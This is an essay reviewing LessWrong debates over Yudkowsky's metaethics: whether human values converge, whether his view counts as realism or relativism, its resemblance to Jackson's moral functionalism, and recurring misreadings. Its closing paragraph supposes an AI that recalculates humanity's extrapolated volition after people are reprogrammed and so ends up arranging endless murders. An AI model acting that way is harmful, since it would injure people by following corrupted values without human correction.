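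The general equation fits the text even less well. If X is a paperclip maximizer, the equation implies that making paperclips is the maximizer's morality. Yudkowsky refused to say this, and in *By Which It May Be Judged* he invented words to avoid it. He wrote that the maximizer looks for "clippyflurphs" where we look for justifications, and that it finds saving lives "unclipperiffic" rather than arbitrary. So it is hardly fair to criticize him for not defending the equation.

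Komponisto could have made the complaint stronger by asking why a speaker's word "right" stands for that speaker's big computation rather than something else. Chappell had described this claim as the background role of preferences. The posts contain vivid illustrations of it, such as Fred and the calculators, but much less argument against philosophers who think moral words refer to something independent of us.

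Douglas_Knight asked what a metaethical theory is for, if not to point to an ethical theory. Komponisto replied that ethics is about which ethical theory is correct, while metaethics is about what it would mean for one to be correct and how we would know. Komponisto also argued that a series should be named after its conclusion, so someone who derived a theory of physics from a theory of art history should call the result physics.

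Komponisto admitted that this was mostly a point about terminology, and even so it's doubtful. "Morality is human CEV" is a claim about what a parent is asking when they wonder whether to steal bread for a hungry child. Philosophers usually call that kind of claim metaethics, and it doesn't tell the parent whether to steal the bread.

### Do human values converge?

Muehlhauser was still confused in October 2013, two and a half years after Chappell's summary had delighted him. In a comment that scored 26 points, he said that Yudkowsky had successfully argued that something like moral realism is possible in a purely physical world. But Yudkowsky also seemed to say that something like moral realism is actually true, and Muehlhauser couldn't find the argument for that. One way to support it would be to show that people's values strongly converge once they have better information and enough time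 to work out their contradictions, but Muehlhauser thought Yudkowsky hadn't really argued for this.

Ishaan told him that he wasn't confused and had found a real problem. The text supports Ishaan, because Yudkowsky gave reasons to hope for convergence in 2008 but never claimed to have established it.

Hallquist asked whether Muehlhauser meant all agents or only psychologically normal humans. Yudkowsky plainly denied that all agents would converge. On whether humans would converge, Hallquist cited Yudkowsky's post *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*, which contains the evolutionary argument that Larry D'Anna had used to defend Yudkowsky in 2008. Hallquist also recalled Yudkowsky's advice to be very careful about blaming moral disagreements on fundamentally different values.

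Muehlhauser called this "sort of an argument" but more of a hand-wave, and offered one of his own. He listed nine works from 1999 to 2012, by David Sobel, Jesse Prinz, Andy Egan and others, that argued for pessimism about convergence. He knew of only one that argued for optimism, by Michael Smith, from 1994.

The nine-to-one split is less decisive than it sounds because, as Ishaan pointed out, many of these works are about whether rational agents must converge, and only some are about humans in particular. The answers could easily differ. Nearly all humans like sugar, for example, though nothing about rationality requires it. Smith, the one optimist Muehlhauser could name, was also writing about rational agents in general. He thinks that fully rational agents would all want the same things in the same circumstances. That would apply even to a fully rational paperclip maximizer, so Smith was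 defending a claim that Yudkowsky rejected.

Ishaan thought the question about humans was empirical, and said Yudkowsky's assumption predicts that if a culture practicing torture and human sacrifice gained our wealth and all our knowledge, its morality would slowly become more like ours, even without outside pressure. Our morality would not become more like theirs. This is hard to test historically, because societies that acquire foreign knowledge usually also acquire foreign traders, missionaries or armies. Philosophers would also first have to settle questions such as whether a value learned in childhood counts as basic. Ishaan suspected that humans don't fully converge, though their values might cluster around a single peak.

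Moss_Piglet raised the case of psychopaths, who make up an estimated one percent of the population. Yudkowsky had limited his hopes for agreement to "neurologically intact" people, but Moss_Piglet cited evidence that psychopathy is a stable evolutionary strategy and not a malfunction. If so, "intact" excludes psychopaths because of their values, and agreement among everyone else is less impressive. Ishaan asked why we should stop at psychopaths, since plenty of ordinary people strongly desire revenge or care about purity. He wasn't very confident that extrapolation would remove these values.

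Another participant was more hopeful because people's lives are increasingly connected. A man who cares only about his family and friends may find that the easiest way to protect them is to vaccinate everyone. As connections grow, he will have more reason to do what is good for the whole species. This is a plausible argument that people will agree on policies, but the man still values his family above strangers. He would stop supporting the vaccination program if he found an easier way to protect his family alone.

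Vaniver made the most useful suggestion about how much agreement the theory needs, which was to ask whether the part of morality that humans share is large enough to guide a single agent's decisions. All human moralities may occupy a tiny part of the space of possible moralities, but that tells us little about whether they share enough for this. The two doctors with one dose of a drug may agree that pain is bad and that lives matter, but that agreement doesn't settle who should get it.

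A reader called Error thought that if human values don't form a narrow enough cluster, the theory might not be much use, though it could still be consistent, with separate standards for different parts of humanity. Vaniver agreed that in that case there would be no point in dropping the "h" from "h-right".

A reader of *By Which It May Be Judged* had worried in 2012 that human intuitions might already diverge too widely for humanity to have a coherent extrapolated volition. Someone replied that most people weigh the important things about equally, which is why Yudkowsky can keep using the example of saving a child. But he chose that example because nearly everyone agrees about it, so it can't show how far agreement extends.

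### Who had understood?

One participant asked, "Did you understand the metaethics sequence, when you read it?" At first readers answered by voting on comments that said yes or no. Hallquist suggested using the site's polling software instead, and the participant added a poll. The thread no longer shows the poll's results, only an identification number. The "yes" comment now has a score of 0 and the "no" comment has −3, but it is hard to tell from these scores how many readers chose each answer, because readers could vote a comment down as well as up.

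Hallquist's reaction shows that the poll leaned toward people who had understood the sequence. He was surprised, given how people talked about it, and wondered whether those who complained of not understanding it were a loud minority. He also asked what might have skewed the poll in that direction.

One likely reason is that people who open a long thread about the metaethics posts aren't typical readers. According to LessWrong's *2012 Survey Results*, only about a quarter of 1,183 respondents had read nearly all of Yudkowsky's Sequences, which include these posts, and 8.4% had never heard of the Sequences. Moss_Piglet suggested that many people who misunderstand something don't know it, which could also explain why so many said yes. But Douglas_Knight pointed out that Hallquist was surprised because he had seen so many people say that they themselves didn't understand.

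The commenter Shmi asked, "How do you know if you understood it?" Shmi also asked whether there was a set of problems to test this. The question scored 21 points, more than almost anything else in the thread. Shmi had reread *The Bedrock of Morality: Arbitrary?* many times and was still confused by its claim that morality is objective. TheAncientGeek thought the decisive test was being able to explain the theory, and said that several people had tried and given up in confusion.

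Nobody wrote the problem set, but Yudkowsky's own examples could supply questions, such as whether killing would be right after the murder pill and whether a paperclip maximizer has a false belief about what is right. Several people's explanations of the theory, at least in their first drafts, give wrong answers to these questions. Ishaan's original definition gives the wrong answer about the pill, as McAllister noticed, and so does gjm's short summary, although gjm knew the right answer. Komponisto's general equation is wrong about the maximizer because it gives the maximizer a morality of its own. An answer about two humans whose deepest values differ would be much harder to mark, since readers have never agreed on what Yudkowsky's "right" refers to in that case.

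A test like this can also count disagreement as misunderstanding. Timtyler remembered the sequence as long, rambling special pleading from premises he didn't share. Byrnema had trouble with Yudkowsky's premise in *The Moral Void* that readers would recoil from the idea that killing babies might be inherently right. Byrnema found it easy to say that killing babies would then be right, and reported that "my morality changes under counterfactuals". Hallquist doubted that the scenario was coherent and compared it to imagining that a statement is both true and false.

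Byrnema first offered the example of babies who were going to suffer. This doesn't challenge Yudkowsky's theory, because his one-place function takes the whole situation as input and can return a different verdict when the situation changes. But Byrnema could also imagine feeling about babies the way people feel about mosquitoes that carry malaria, and saw no contradiction in having that value. That is much closer to the murder pill, and Byrnema didn't share Yudkowsky's reaction to it.

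Byrnema mostly accepted that no moral argument would persuade every mind, but still wished that one could. Byrnema was astonished when Hallquist said the same is true of mathematics and science. Someone explained that a computer programmed to print "2 + 2 = 5" won't change its output no matter how good the argument is. TheAncientGeek answered that you can't persuade rocks either, and that nobody who believes in universally compelling arguments has ever meant to include them. Hallquist told Byrnema he would need to write a post about it, and soon afterward published *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science*.

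## Is it realism or relativism? The dispute over labels

Hallquist searched the old comments for what had bothered readers and mostly found arguments about whether Yudkowsky was a relativist. By the end of 2013, readers had also called the theory realism, anti-realism, subjectivism and "subjective realism", even though they often agreed about what Yudkowsky was claiming.

### Roko's thread

Much of the argument took place in the comments on Roko's post *Strong moral realism, meta-ethics and pseudo-questions*, from around 2010. Roko, who had defended a canonical system of values against Yudkowsky in 2008, was answering Toby Ord's complaint that many LessWrong posts gave moral realism almost no chance of being true. Ord thought these amateurs were clearly overconfident, because 56.3% of philosophers in the PhilPapers Survey accepted or leaned towards moral realism and only 27.7% anti-realism.

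Roko doubted that these philosophers believed anything as extreme as what LessWrong was rejecting. He defined "strong moral realism" as the claim that, given enough computing power and an accurate picture of the world, almost all beings, whether human, alien or AI, would agree on how the universe ought to be and help to bring it about. He had once half believed this. He thought most philosophers who called themselves realists meant only that there were moral "facts" in some sense that didn't lead them to expect anything different from what an anti-realist would expect.

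Roko put Yudkowsky's theory in the same group. He pictured it as a long, unstated list of criteria that Yudkowsky uses to judge any arrangement of matter as good or bad. He argued that we don't treat such a list as we treat facts. We don't prefer a shorter list to a longer one, or expect aliens to have discovered the same list, and an alien who learned how we came by ours wouldn't revise its own to match. We also don't update the list on evidence, because we want it to stay as it is. Roko concluded that this kind of realism behaves exactly like anti-realism, and that the word "fact" had become a "Grand Badge Of Authority" that people pin on their morals.

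His last point is weaker than the others. On Yudkowsky's theory, the list stays fixed, but nobody knows exactly what is on it, so people should change their beliefs about it when they hear a good argument, just as they do with ordinary facts.

Yudkowsky replied to the point about length that we have good reason to prefer simpler theories of what causes physical events, but no such reason to think a simpler axiom is truer. He held that only physical events and logical implications can make a statement true, and that logical implications could be part of what makes a moral statement true. Roko's test would therefore exclude mathematics as well. The point about aliens is harder to answer by comparison with mathematics, because we would expect aliens to discover prime numbers on their own. They could work out what is right by studying us, but they would otherwise have no reason to try.

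Yudkowsky thought the label "realism" was ambiguous. He accepted it in the sense that questions about what is right are well formed and have true answers. But it could also mean that morality is some transcendent stuff that compels every agent to obey and could make murder right if it were in a different state, which he thought was absurd. He preferred the label "cognitivist" because it covers only the first meaning.

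### What the public would call it

The commenter komponisto told Yudkowsky that if he announced that there are moral facts, people would assume he meant transcendent ones. Komponisto said the public already called the view they shared "moral relativism". Komponisto also remembered that some early critics, probably including komponisto, had objected to how vigorously Yudkowsky denied being a relativist, not to the theory itself. Yudkowsky had taken this objection as a failure to follow his logic.

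The 2008 comments partly support this memory. The reader who advised Yudkowsky to be an "out-of-the-closet-relativist" seems to have been objecting mainly to how he described his view. But Allan, who called the theory "anti-realist relativism", thought morality could have an objective foundation and wanted a different theory.

Yudkowsky disagreed about what ordinary people believe. He thought the naive position was just that it's wrong to sneak into Jane's tent and steal her water-gourd, and that people start talking about transcendent stuff only after a good deal of bad philosophy. Another commenter thought that neither label would suit the public. Yudkowsky's defenders believed both that goodness has no separate essence and that people can be wrong about moral facts. The commenter thought most people understand "relativism" to rule out the second belief, and knew of no common word for the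 combination. Komponisto found this uncharitable to the public, since surely everyone admits that people are sometimes mistaken even about what they themselves think.

Komponisto also offered a definition, by which the theory is relativist because it refers to particular agents, namely humans. This exposes it to a charge of chauvinism. If we prefer that children live and the baby-eating aliens prefer to eat them, someone can ask why we should act on our preference rather than theirs. Komponisto thought the honest answer was "because that's what we prefer", and that people dislike it because it seems to let human cultures override one another's preferences in the same way.

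Yudkowsky accepted the definition but denied that it applied to him. His answer to the question was that children should live and have fun, not die, which doesn't mention humans. He agreed that facts about human brains explain why this answer moves him. But he said that if he counted those facts among the reasons for saving a child, he would be a relativist and would also have to say that eating babies would be right if we wanted to eat them.

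One respondent came close to settling this part of the dispute by arguing that the two sides use the word "morality" differently. A relativist calls any standard a morality if it would move some agent after full reflection, whereas Yudkowsky reserves the word for the standard that in fact moves humans. A relativist would call that standard "the morality that humans in fact have". Both can agree that all humans share one standard, that it condemns eating babies, that the aliens' standard favors it, and that no argument would change the aliens' minds. They then disagree only about how to use a word, much as Ishaan later said about the two senses of "good".

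The choice of word can still affect how people treat an opponent. Yudkowsky had said that the aliens and humans don't disagree about morality, and that a computer program mistranslates the aliens' word as "morality". One commenter asked how Yudkowsky could tell a mistranslation from a disagreement, and rewrote his explanation with Spaniards in place of aliens. The commenter then rewrote it for an opponent of abolition, who says that morality is about the proper relationship between races, and that abolitionists would agree if someone corrected the translation.

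Yudkowsky's theory lets him answer that the slaveholder is probably wrong by the slaveholder's own standard, but the wording doesn't specify when to use that answer. Elsewhere in the thread, he said that assuming two humans mean different things by "moral" is drastic because it shuts down discussion, and that we owe each other the courtesy of proceeding as if we disagree. Someone asked whether he could see why people got annoyed when he built that courtesy into his terminology.

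A second practical difficulty arises if a human tells one of the baby-eating aliens, "We should sign a treaty banning antimatter weapons." In Yudkowsky's usage this means that signing is right, which the alien may accept without caring. A defender replied that a good treaty would be right for humans to sign and "babyeating" for the aliens to sign, so the human could say "Let us sign it." The objector thought this gave up an ordinary use of "should" for no good reason. A third commenter suggested that English also has a "should" of rationality, and that in this sense both sides should sign. If so, morality and rationality can require different things, and the commenter expected some philosophers to object to that.

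Others thought the new vocabulary only moved the problem. One commenter reported going from moral anti-realist to "a moral realist, a babyeating realist, and normative judgement anti-realist". In this commenter's view, there were now facts about what is moral and facts about what is babyeating, but still no fact about which to choose. Yudkowsky's defenders replied that "which should I choose?" is already a moral question. Yudkowsky had given Allan the same reply in 2008, and it was no more convincing to readers this time.

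### Speaking as a human

Further down the thread, commenters discussed what would make a morality objective. One imagined a machine that takes in an agent's values and works out what that agent should do. The machine gives different agents different answers but always calculates them the same way, and the commenter thought this was enough to avoid relativism. Another objected that a truth which holds for me but not for you is what people mean by subjective. A third replied that people have different heights, though each person's height is an objective fact.

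The objector had a good answer to this. A statement about Ann's height is about Ann, so it needn't be true of Ben. But if Ann and Ben judge the same theft, and it is wrong "for Ann" and fine "for Ben", the two verdicts are about one act and would contradict each other without the names attached.

Another participant tried to clarify the dispute by listing three positions: that there is one objectively measurable value system, that there is one for each agent, or that there are none. Someone answered that nobody holds the third and that the first is ambiguous, because if a speaker talks "in character", as a being with particular values, "there is one value system" means "namely mine" and follows from the second position. This commenter thought the problem with Yudkowsky's sequence was that he had written it "in character (as a human)", which nobody should do when writing metaethics.

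This is a good description of how the posts read. When Yudkowsky says that the paperclip maximizer doesn't do what is right, he uses "right" in his own sense, as people normally do, but a reader who expects a neutral survey of possible minds will hear him declaring that his side has won.

Someone replied that people always write in character, and that a philosopher who stops using "morality" in its normal sense is no longer explaining morality. The critic answered that we can discuss a language from outside even while writing in English, and that metaethics shouldn't take the meaning of "morality" as settled. Writers can satisfy both by saying whether they are using a word or describing how others use it. A linguist can write "French speakers use *chat* for cats" and then, in French, call the animal a *chat*. Yudkowsky often switched between the two within a paragraph, although he tried to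 keep them apart with the terms "h-right" and "p-right".

### Jack and the word "water"

In the 2013 thread, Jack said that the theory was clear enough, at least if Chappell's summary was accurate, but that it was confusing why everyone insisted on calling it realism. As Jack described it, an animal species on Earth has partly ordered preferences about how the world should be, and its English-speaking members use words like "right" for these preferences. Jack thought this was plain moral subjectivism and that people were playing word games to avoid the name, perhaps because they had spent too long arguing with theists or had grown annoyed with people who called themselves moral relativists.

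Jack knew about the murder pill and accepted that "right" works much like a rigid designator, but thought this only hides the causal history of our moral beliefs. In Jack's view, our attitudes determine which things go on the list, and since nobody can write the list out, in practice we have to keep consulting our attitudes.

Hallquist replied that Jack was making a mistake about meaning. English speakers determine what the word "water" means by how they use it, but a sentence about water isn't a sentence about English speakers. In the same way, human attitudes could determine what "right" means without making "murder is wrong" a sentence about human attitudes.

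Jack said the original comment had already covered this, and offered humor as a different comparison. Some mathematical function describes everything Hallquist finds funny, just as another describes the behavior of atoms. If the existence of a function is enough to make morality objective, then humor and everything else are objective too.

Hallquist's analogy answers the charge that moral sentences are about us, but not Jack's other point, because water is a natural kind. The water in rivers would have the same chemistry even if nobody had grouped it under one word, whereas the items on the moral list may have nothing in common except that we care about them.

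Jack's comparison with humor has the same gap as Bensinger's with ice cream, since puns would stop being funny if nobody laughed at them. But if that is the only difference between humor and morality, it is a difference in how we use the words "funny" and "right", and Byrnema, in the same thread, didn't use "right" the way Yudkowsky did.

Carinthium criticized Jack from the other side, arguing that moral sentences aren't about attitudes because hardly anyone has ever meant them that way. Carinthium said that a Stone Age man who called something wrong wasn't thinking about preferences at any level, and concluded that nearly all moral claims in history have been false or nonsense. Jack agreed that this was one way to look at it but found subjectivism "more charitable and friendlier", and suspected that the choice between the two views was only about words.

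### Douglas_Knight and the encyclopedias

Douglas_Knight wrote that Yudkowsky loudly claims to be a cognitivist, loudly denies being a relativist, and "quietly equivocates on realism". Knight thought Yudkowsky was right to equivocate, because "subjectivist" would mislead people when he rejects the description of his morality as mind-dependent, and "realist" would mislead them when he doesn't believe in anything transcendent.

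Knight began by mistakenly suggesting that philosophers often set cognitivism against realism. Gjm thought this was backwards. Jack explained that all realists are cognitivists by definition, while anti-realist cognitivists are either error theorists, like Mackie, or subjectivists. If Yudkowsky was an anti-realist cognitivist, as Knight had said, he had to be one of these two.

Knight didn't trust philosophers to use these words consistently and pointed to Geoffrey Sayre-McCord, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on moral realism. According to the encyclopedia's entry on moral anti-realism, Sayre-McCord counts subjectivism as a form of realism. Jack answered that this usage is nonstandard and that other philosophers treat it as such. Knight accused Jack of wanting to confuse laymen so that philosophers could understand, and doubted that philosophers would understand either. Jack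 replied that, as far as anyone could tell, nobody understood, and that reading a couple of encyclopedia articles would hardly make things worse.

Sayre-McCord's encyclopedia entry on realism defines it as the view that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of them are true, and says that only some accounts also require independence from human thought. By that definition, both Yudkowsky and ordinary subjectivists are realists. The encyclopedia's entry on anti-realism, like Jack, requires a realist to hold that moral facts are independent of minds, and it counts subjectivists as anti-realists. So Jack was right that the terms have a standard use, and Knight was right that a reader could look up "moral realism" in a good reference work and find a definition that fits Yudkowsky.

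Even on Jack's definition the answer isn't obvious, because of Chappell's earlier distinction between what "right" refers to and what makes it refer to that. Knight was thinking of the referent, which doesn't change with our attitudes, while Jack was thinking of what makes "right" refer to it, which is entirely a matter of our attitudes.

Muehlhauser had similarly written in *Pluralistic Moral Reductionism* (2011) that whether morality is objective depends on what people mean by "objective", and he numbered the common meanings to keep them apart. The commenter buybuydandavis, who claimed to be both a subjectivist and a realist, showed how hard the meanings are to apply by asking which opinion represents a man's mind if he thinks eating cows is fine but would think otherwise if he knew more and thought longer.

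Jack also distinguished relativism from subjectivism. If "wrong" meant "illegal", wrongness would be relative because it would vary from country to country, but it wouldn't be subjective, since we could look it up in the statute book. Morality could also depend on human attitudes and still be the same for everyone, if everyone's attitudes agreed. Jack guessed that Yudkowsky held something like this second view, with morality depending on the attitudes people would have with perfect reasoning and information, but admitted to a habit of reading their own view into Yudkowsky's.

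### The wiki's answer

The metaethics entry in LessWrong's wiki is the nearest thing to an official summary. According to the entry, Yudkowsky worried that the sequence had failed to convey his central point. The entry likens his view most closely to Frank Jackson's moral functionalism, as Yudkowsky himself had done in a 2011 exchange with Muehlhauser, and says he "could be loosely characterized" as a cognitivist but not a realist.

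Jackson's theory comes from the philosophy of mind. Functionalists about the mind explain a word like "pain" by its role in our everyday understanding of people, where injuries cause pain, and pain makes people wince and try to get away. Pain is whatever state plays that role. Jackson and Pettit, in *Moral Functionalism*, apply the same method to ethics. They call our everyday moral thinking "folk morality" and hold that an act is right if it has the property that plays the "is morally right" role in that thinking.

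As a simplified illustration, suppose someone lists everything people commonly believe about rightness, such as that keeping promises is usually right, that cruelty isn't, and that a right act is one we have reason to do. They then replace "right" with a blank throughout the list. If some property of acts fits the blank better than any other, that property is rightness, and it may be complicated but still natural.

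Like Yudkowsky's big computation, Jackson and Pettit's account allows a moral word to refer to something that nobody can yet describe, and it needs nothing outside the natural world. But Jackson and Pettit start from a theory that a whole community shares, while the wiki describes the subject matter of moral thinking "in any single human" and adds that different humans' subject matters may overlap heavily. Jackson and Pettit can therefore explain Bob and Sally's disagreement about abortion more easily, as long as Bob and Sally belong to the same community.

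The wiki's other claim fits badly with this comparison. It says that someone who isn't a moral realist denies that moral sentences refer to facts about the world. But if "right" stands for a property that acts have, "that act was right" states a fact about the act. Yudkowsky had told Roko in 2008 that by "good" he meant facts like whether someone dragged the child off the tracks. The entry may mean that the standard itself is logical, not physical, which is closer to what he says. But applying a logical standard to a particular rescue still yields a claim about that rescue.

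Philosophers usually discuss theories like Jackson's under moral naturalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* reports that such views appeal to many people because they combine the advantages of naturalism and realism, but that many others think they don't adequately account for how we use moral concepts. Chappell's objections to Yudkowsky are of this kind.

The passage on Yudkowsky's own view, including "not a moral realist", is the same in the November 2021 and February 2025 versions of the entry, but the opening changed. The 2021 version began with an academic definition of metaethics and asked whether moral judgments are "objective or subjective, relative or absolute". By 2025, editors had replaced this with the questions "What kind of stuff is goodness made of?" and "How would we compute goodness?", which sound much more like Yudkowsky.

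Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, which LessWrong now also hosts, gives the opposite verdict. It sets out Yudkowsky's theory at length and says that the theory rescues both cognitivism and moral realism, by which it means that there is a fact of the matter about how right something is. It also says that the theory can't rescue the feeling that a valid moral argument has to move everyone who hears it. The page warns that hiding this behind a word game could be dangerous if it tricked AI developers into thinking that machines do right by default.

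The same page contains the best evidence for the relativist label. It identifies "right", for each person at a single moment, with a fixed logical object, the result of extrapolating that person. The definition doesn't guarantee that Ann's object will match Ben's, so whether the label fits depends on whether different people's extrapolations converge, as with Allan's charge in 2008.

Some readers think the summaries don't state a theory at all. In a later thread, one commenter pasted the wiki's paragraph as an improvement on a summary by ChatGPT, and defended Yudkowsky by saying that our inability to specify human values was exactly the problem he had pointed out. Someone replied that nobody knows whether human values exist as a coherent object either, so his metaethics amounts to "ethics is X", where X is undefined and may not exist. The complaint that X is undefined is too harsh, because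 we can say what kind of thing a word refers to before we can describe it fully, as people did with "water" long before chemistry. The complaint that X may not exist repeats Dai's worry about coherence, which the wiki doesn't answer.

### From relativist to realist

In *Two Dogmas of LessWrong* (2022), a writer called omnizoid complained, much as Ord had, that the site's readers were far too confident on questions that divide philosophers. One of the two dogmas is the rejection of "robust" moral realism, the view that there are moral facts that don't reduce to facts about minds or anything else in nature. Specifying "robust" realism avoids most of the dispute over Yudkowsky's label, because nearly everyone who had argued about it agreed that there are no such facts. The distinction also makes Ord's survey figures hard to use, since a philosopher who ticks "moral realism" may agree with omnizoid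 or with Jackson, and only those who agree with omnizoid disagree with Yudkowsky about what exists.

In more recent discussions, critics have tended to call Yudkowsky too much of a realist. One writer accused people who appeal to coherent extrapolated volition of "crypto-realism", meaning that they still talk as if there were moral facts but replace those facts with an imaginary wiser self. A sympathetic commenter, whose own views were closer to nihilism, called Yudkowsky and his colleagues "moral-realism-adjacent" because they speak of "the future's potential value" as if humanity had a single scale for measuring it. Another participant thought the theory was straightforwardly realist in standard terminology, and cited its similarity to Jackson's. The theory hadn't changed since komponisto called it relativism, but these critics started from the view that there are only people's preferences,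 so even a standard that depends on human minds seemed quite realist to them.

The writer who complained of crypto-realism wasn't satisfied with the correct label, and objected that any procedure for idealizing a person either uses moral knowledge, which makes it circular, or leaves it out, in which case we can still ask why anyone ought to obey the result. The participant who had called the theory realist answered that "I ought to do X" just means "doing X is right". If that means X would serve our extrapolated volition, the participant argued, then it has an ordinary truth value and there is no further question of why we ought to do X. The writer replied that rephrasing the sentence doesn't supply the authority that seemed to be missing. The participant doubted that there was any such authority to supply, and pointed out that a psychopath can believe an act is wrong without being moved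 to avoid it.

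## The misreadings that kept recurring

When critics called Yudkowsky an egoist or a relativist, his defenders usually answered, often correctly, that the critics had misunderstood him. Five mistaken versions of the theory recur in the threads from 2008 onward, and for each one Yudkowsky had written a sentence that rules it out. But most of the objections remain after the mistakes are corrected.

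### What I want and what we want

Many readers took "right" to mean whatever the speaker now wants. Yudkowsky ruled this out in *The Meaning of Right*, where he called rightness an abstract computation "not tied to the state of anyone's brain, including your own brain". If a woman starts to approve of killing, she will act and talk differently, but the computation will still give the same answer about killing.

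One commenter under *Abstracted Idealized Dynamics* understood this and still objected. They supposed that everyone's brain contains a program for evaluating actions. On this account, a verdict is moral if it stays the same when we imagine the person being judged having a different program. "He shouldn't kill her" is moral because it would still hold if he had a taste for killing, while "He should order the chocolate" is not, because he might come to prefer vanilla.

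This captures the murder pill very well, but the commenter concluded that moral judgments are just the personal preferences that happen to pass the test. They would be like the primes printed by a program that counts 1, 2, 3 and so on, which deserve a name even though the program has no special machinery for producing them.

Yudkowsky could grant most of this and reply that a preference for children to live is still about children. But the test doesn't show that people agree. As the commenter pointed out, people differ in many of their preferences, and there seems to be little reason to expect them to differ less in the ones that pass this test.

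Other readers took "right" to mean what humans want. An early commenter on *The Meaning of Right* thought the big computation should return something like the percentage of people who would agree that an outcome was good. On that view, a drug in the water supply that changed the percentage would also change what is right. Yudkowsky rejected this in *Morality as Fixed Computation*, writing that "what we name by 'right' is a fixed question, or perhaps a fixed framework". He added in the comments that if some unwanted force rewrote a person's preferences, it would harm that person, and something other than "should" would then direct their actions.

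Yudkowsky still wanted to allow for moral progress, and Toby Ord asked how much change could count as progress. Suppose a man at twenty approves of the values he will hold at forty, and at forty approves of the values he will hold at sixty, but at twenty would have rejected the values he will hold at sixty. Ord asked whether two good changes had added up to a bad one. Yudkowsky called it progress, and said the ancient Greeks might well be horrified by parts of our civilization.

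So a person's values can legitimately change into ones the person would once have hated, as long as each change grew out of the values before it. That seems right about the abolition of slavery. But a patient manipulator might also lead people to love murder through small steps, each of which they accept. Yudkowsky can object that other routes from the same starting point lead to different values, but then he is relying on most of those routes to end in similar values.

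### Persuading every mind

Some readers assumed that if morality is objective, a good enough moral argument must move any mind that hears it, but Yudkowsky had already denied this, writing that "the space of possible mind designs is too large to permit universally compelling arguments". In *By Which It May Be Judged*, he later compared moral starting points to axioms, which he described as pointers to what a conversation is about. On this view, a paperclip maximizer ignores a moral argument because it is concerned with a different subject, not because it fails to follow the argument.

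Allan Crossman's objection, in the comments on *Morality as Fixed Computation*, didn't depend on this mistake. He saw no objective way to show that one person's "blob of a computation" is more correct than another's, except by the standards of the blobs themselves, and he took that to be relativism.

Larry D'Anna replied that he was willing to call a paperclip maximizer an abomination, whereas a relativist would surely think it meaningless to morally judge something so alien. Some relativists might think so, but Crossman had already allowed for judgments like D'Anna's, which condemn the maximizer by a human standard. Crossman wanted a way to rank the standards without relying on any of them. Yudkowsky thought nobody could make sense of that request, so he and Crossman largely agreed about what the theory offers but disagreed about whether anything was missing.

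### Advice to everyone

Readers who called the theory egoism thought it meant everyone should pursue their own preferences. But Yudkowsky had written that the rightness function "does not accept a person as an argument", using "argument" in the programmer's sense of an input. A murderer's preferences are not an input, so Yudkowsky's judgment that the murderer shouldn't kill applies however much the murderer enjoys killing.

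Part of the egoist reading survives if each speaker has a separate standard. Suppose that when Ann asks what she should do, "should" stands for the things she would value after hearing every argument. The true answer will always be to promote those things. Ben will get the corresponding answer about his own values, and so will a murderer whom no argument would reform. None of them can truly say that everyone should follow their own values, but each gets the answer an egoist would predict about what they themselves should do. They needn't be selfish, since Ann may value other people's happiness above her own. But none of them could ever discover that their deepest values were the wrong ones to act on.

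### Infallibility

That leads to the charge that the theory makes people infallible about morality. Yudkowsky had anticipated it in *The Meaning of Right*, where he wrote that "there's no general principle that says you're infallible". He imagined a man who finds interracial marriage disgusting and calls this his moral intuition. Yudkowsky replied that there is no general rule to obey intuitions. The man has merely mentioned his intuition, as a psychologist might, whereas someone who argues that a marriage between consenting adults hurts nobody is using one. The man can weigh that argument against his disgust and find that he was wrong.

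In the comments on *Abstracted Idealized Dynamics*, Richard Chappell worried that the theory makes it impossible to be stubbornly wrong. Suppose a man believes that all lives count equally and also that foreigners' lives count for less, and no argument will change either belief. Most of us would call him mistaken. But if his morality is whatever his moral thinking computes, the contradiction seems to be part of his morality, and he is computing it correctly.

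Yudkowsky could compare him to a broken calculator, which we judge by the arithmetic it was meant to do. Chappell had also asked what makes one program the person's real morality, since the physical facts about a brain fit many different programs, depending on which details we ignore. A commenter answered that physical facts never determine which computation anything is performing, and that bridges stand up although engineers lack a perfect model of the universe. But an engineer's model approximates something that exists, and Chappell doubted that the brain contained one definite morality to approximate.

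The theory therefore allows easily for everyday moral mistakes, such as those that come from misjudging the facts or never having heard a good argument, but much less easily for a mistake that no argument would correct.

### One sentence in three situations

One test shows how these misreadings differ from the more careful interpretations. It involves a pill that makes people want to kill so thoroughly that no argument would change them back. The test is whether the sentence "Killing is wrong" is true in three cases. In the first, we say it without having taken the pill, about an imagined world where some people, including us, have taken it. In the second, someone in that world who has taken the pill says it. In the third, all of us in the actual world take the pill tomorrow and then say it. People who wanted to kill would probably not say this, but we can ask whether it would be true if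 they did.

Under simple subjectivism, whether an act is right depends on the speaker's attitudes in the world under discussion. If the speaker fixes the standard, as in Chappell's summary, the speaker's values at the time of speaking determine a list that applies to every world. If humanity fixes it, the list comes from values that humans in general share.

For a realist, none of these attitudes matter. The realist verdicts below assume that killing really is wrong and that people who take the pill still use "wrong" for the same thing.

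| Who says "Killing is wrong" | Simple subjectivism | Standard fixed by the speaker | Standard fixed by humanity | Attitude-independent realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| We say it today, about a world where some people, including us, have taken the pill | False | True | True | True |
| Someone in that world who took the pill says it | False | False | True, since most people there are unchanged | True |
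| All of us take the pill tomorrow and then say it | False | False | True if today's human values set the standard, false if tomorrow's do | True |

Yudkowsky's murder pill and nshepperd's cake example are both instances of the case in the top row, which separates simple subjectivism from the other views. A subjectivist could avoid the verdict "false" by insisting that we judge the imagined world by our present attitudes, but that is very close to letting the speaker fix the standard.

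The other three views agree about the pill, so it can't help us choose between them. A reader can accept everything Yudkowsky says about it and still call him a relativist without misunderstanding anything. A realist would also give the same verdict, but that doesn't show that Yudkowsky is a realist.

The person in the imagined world has a standard that differs from humanity's. So does Chappell's KillerRichard, and Chappell took KillerRichard's "right" to refer to KillerRichard's own list. If the standard is humanity's instead, KillerRichard says something false when he shouts that murder is right.

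If everyone takes the pill, a human standard and a realist one can give different answers. Yudkowsky insisted that changing people tomorrow wouldn't change what we mean by "right" today, but this leaves open what we would mean tomorrow. Tom McCabe had imagined Dark Lords who reprogram everyone to like murder, and a reader of *Morality as Fixed Computation* asked whether an AI should work out humanity's extrapolated volition once, when first switched on, or keep recalculating it as people change. The reader thought one phrase in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* implied recalculating. If so, and if the Dark Lords' changes went too deep for argument to undo, the AI would end up arranging endless murders.

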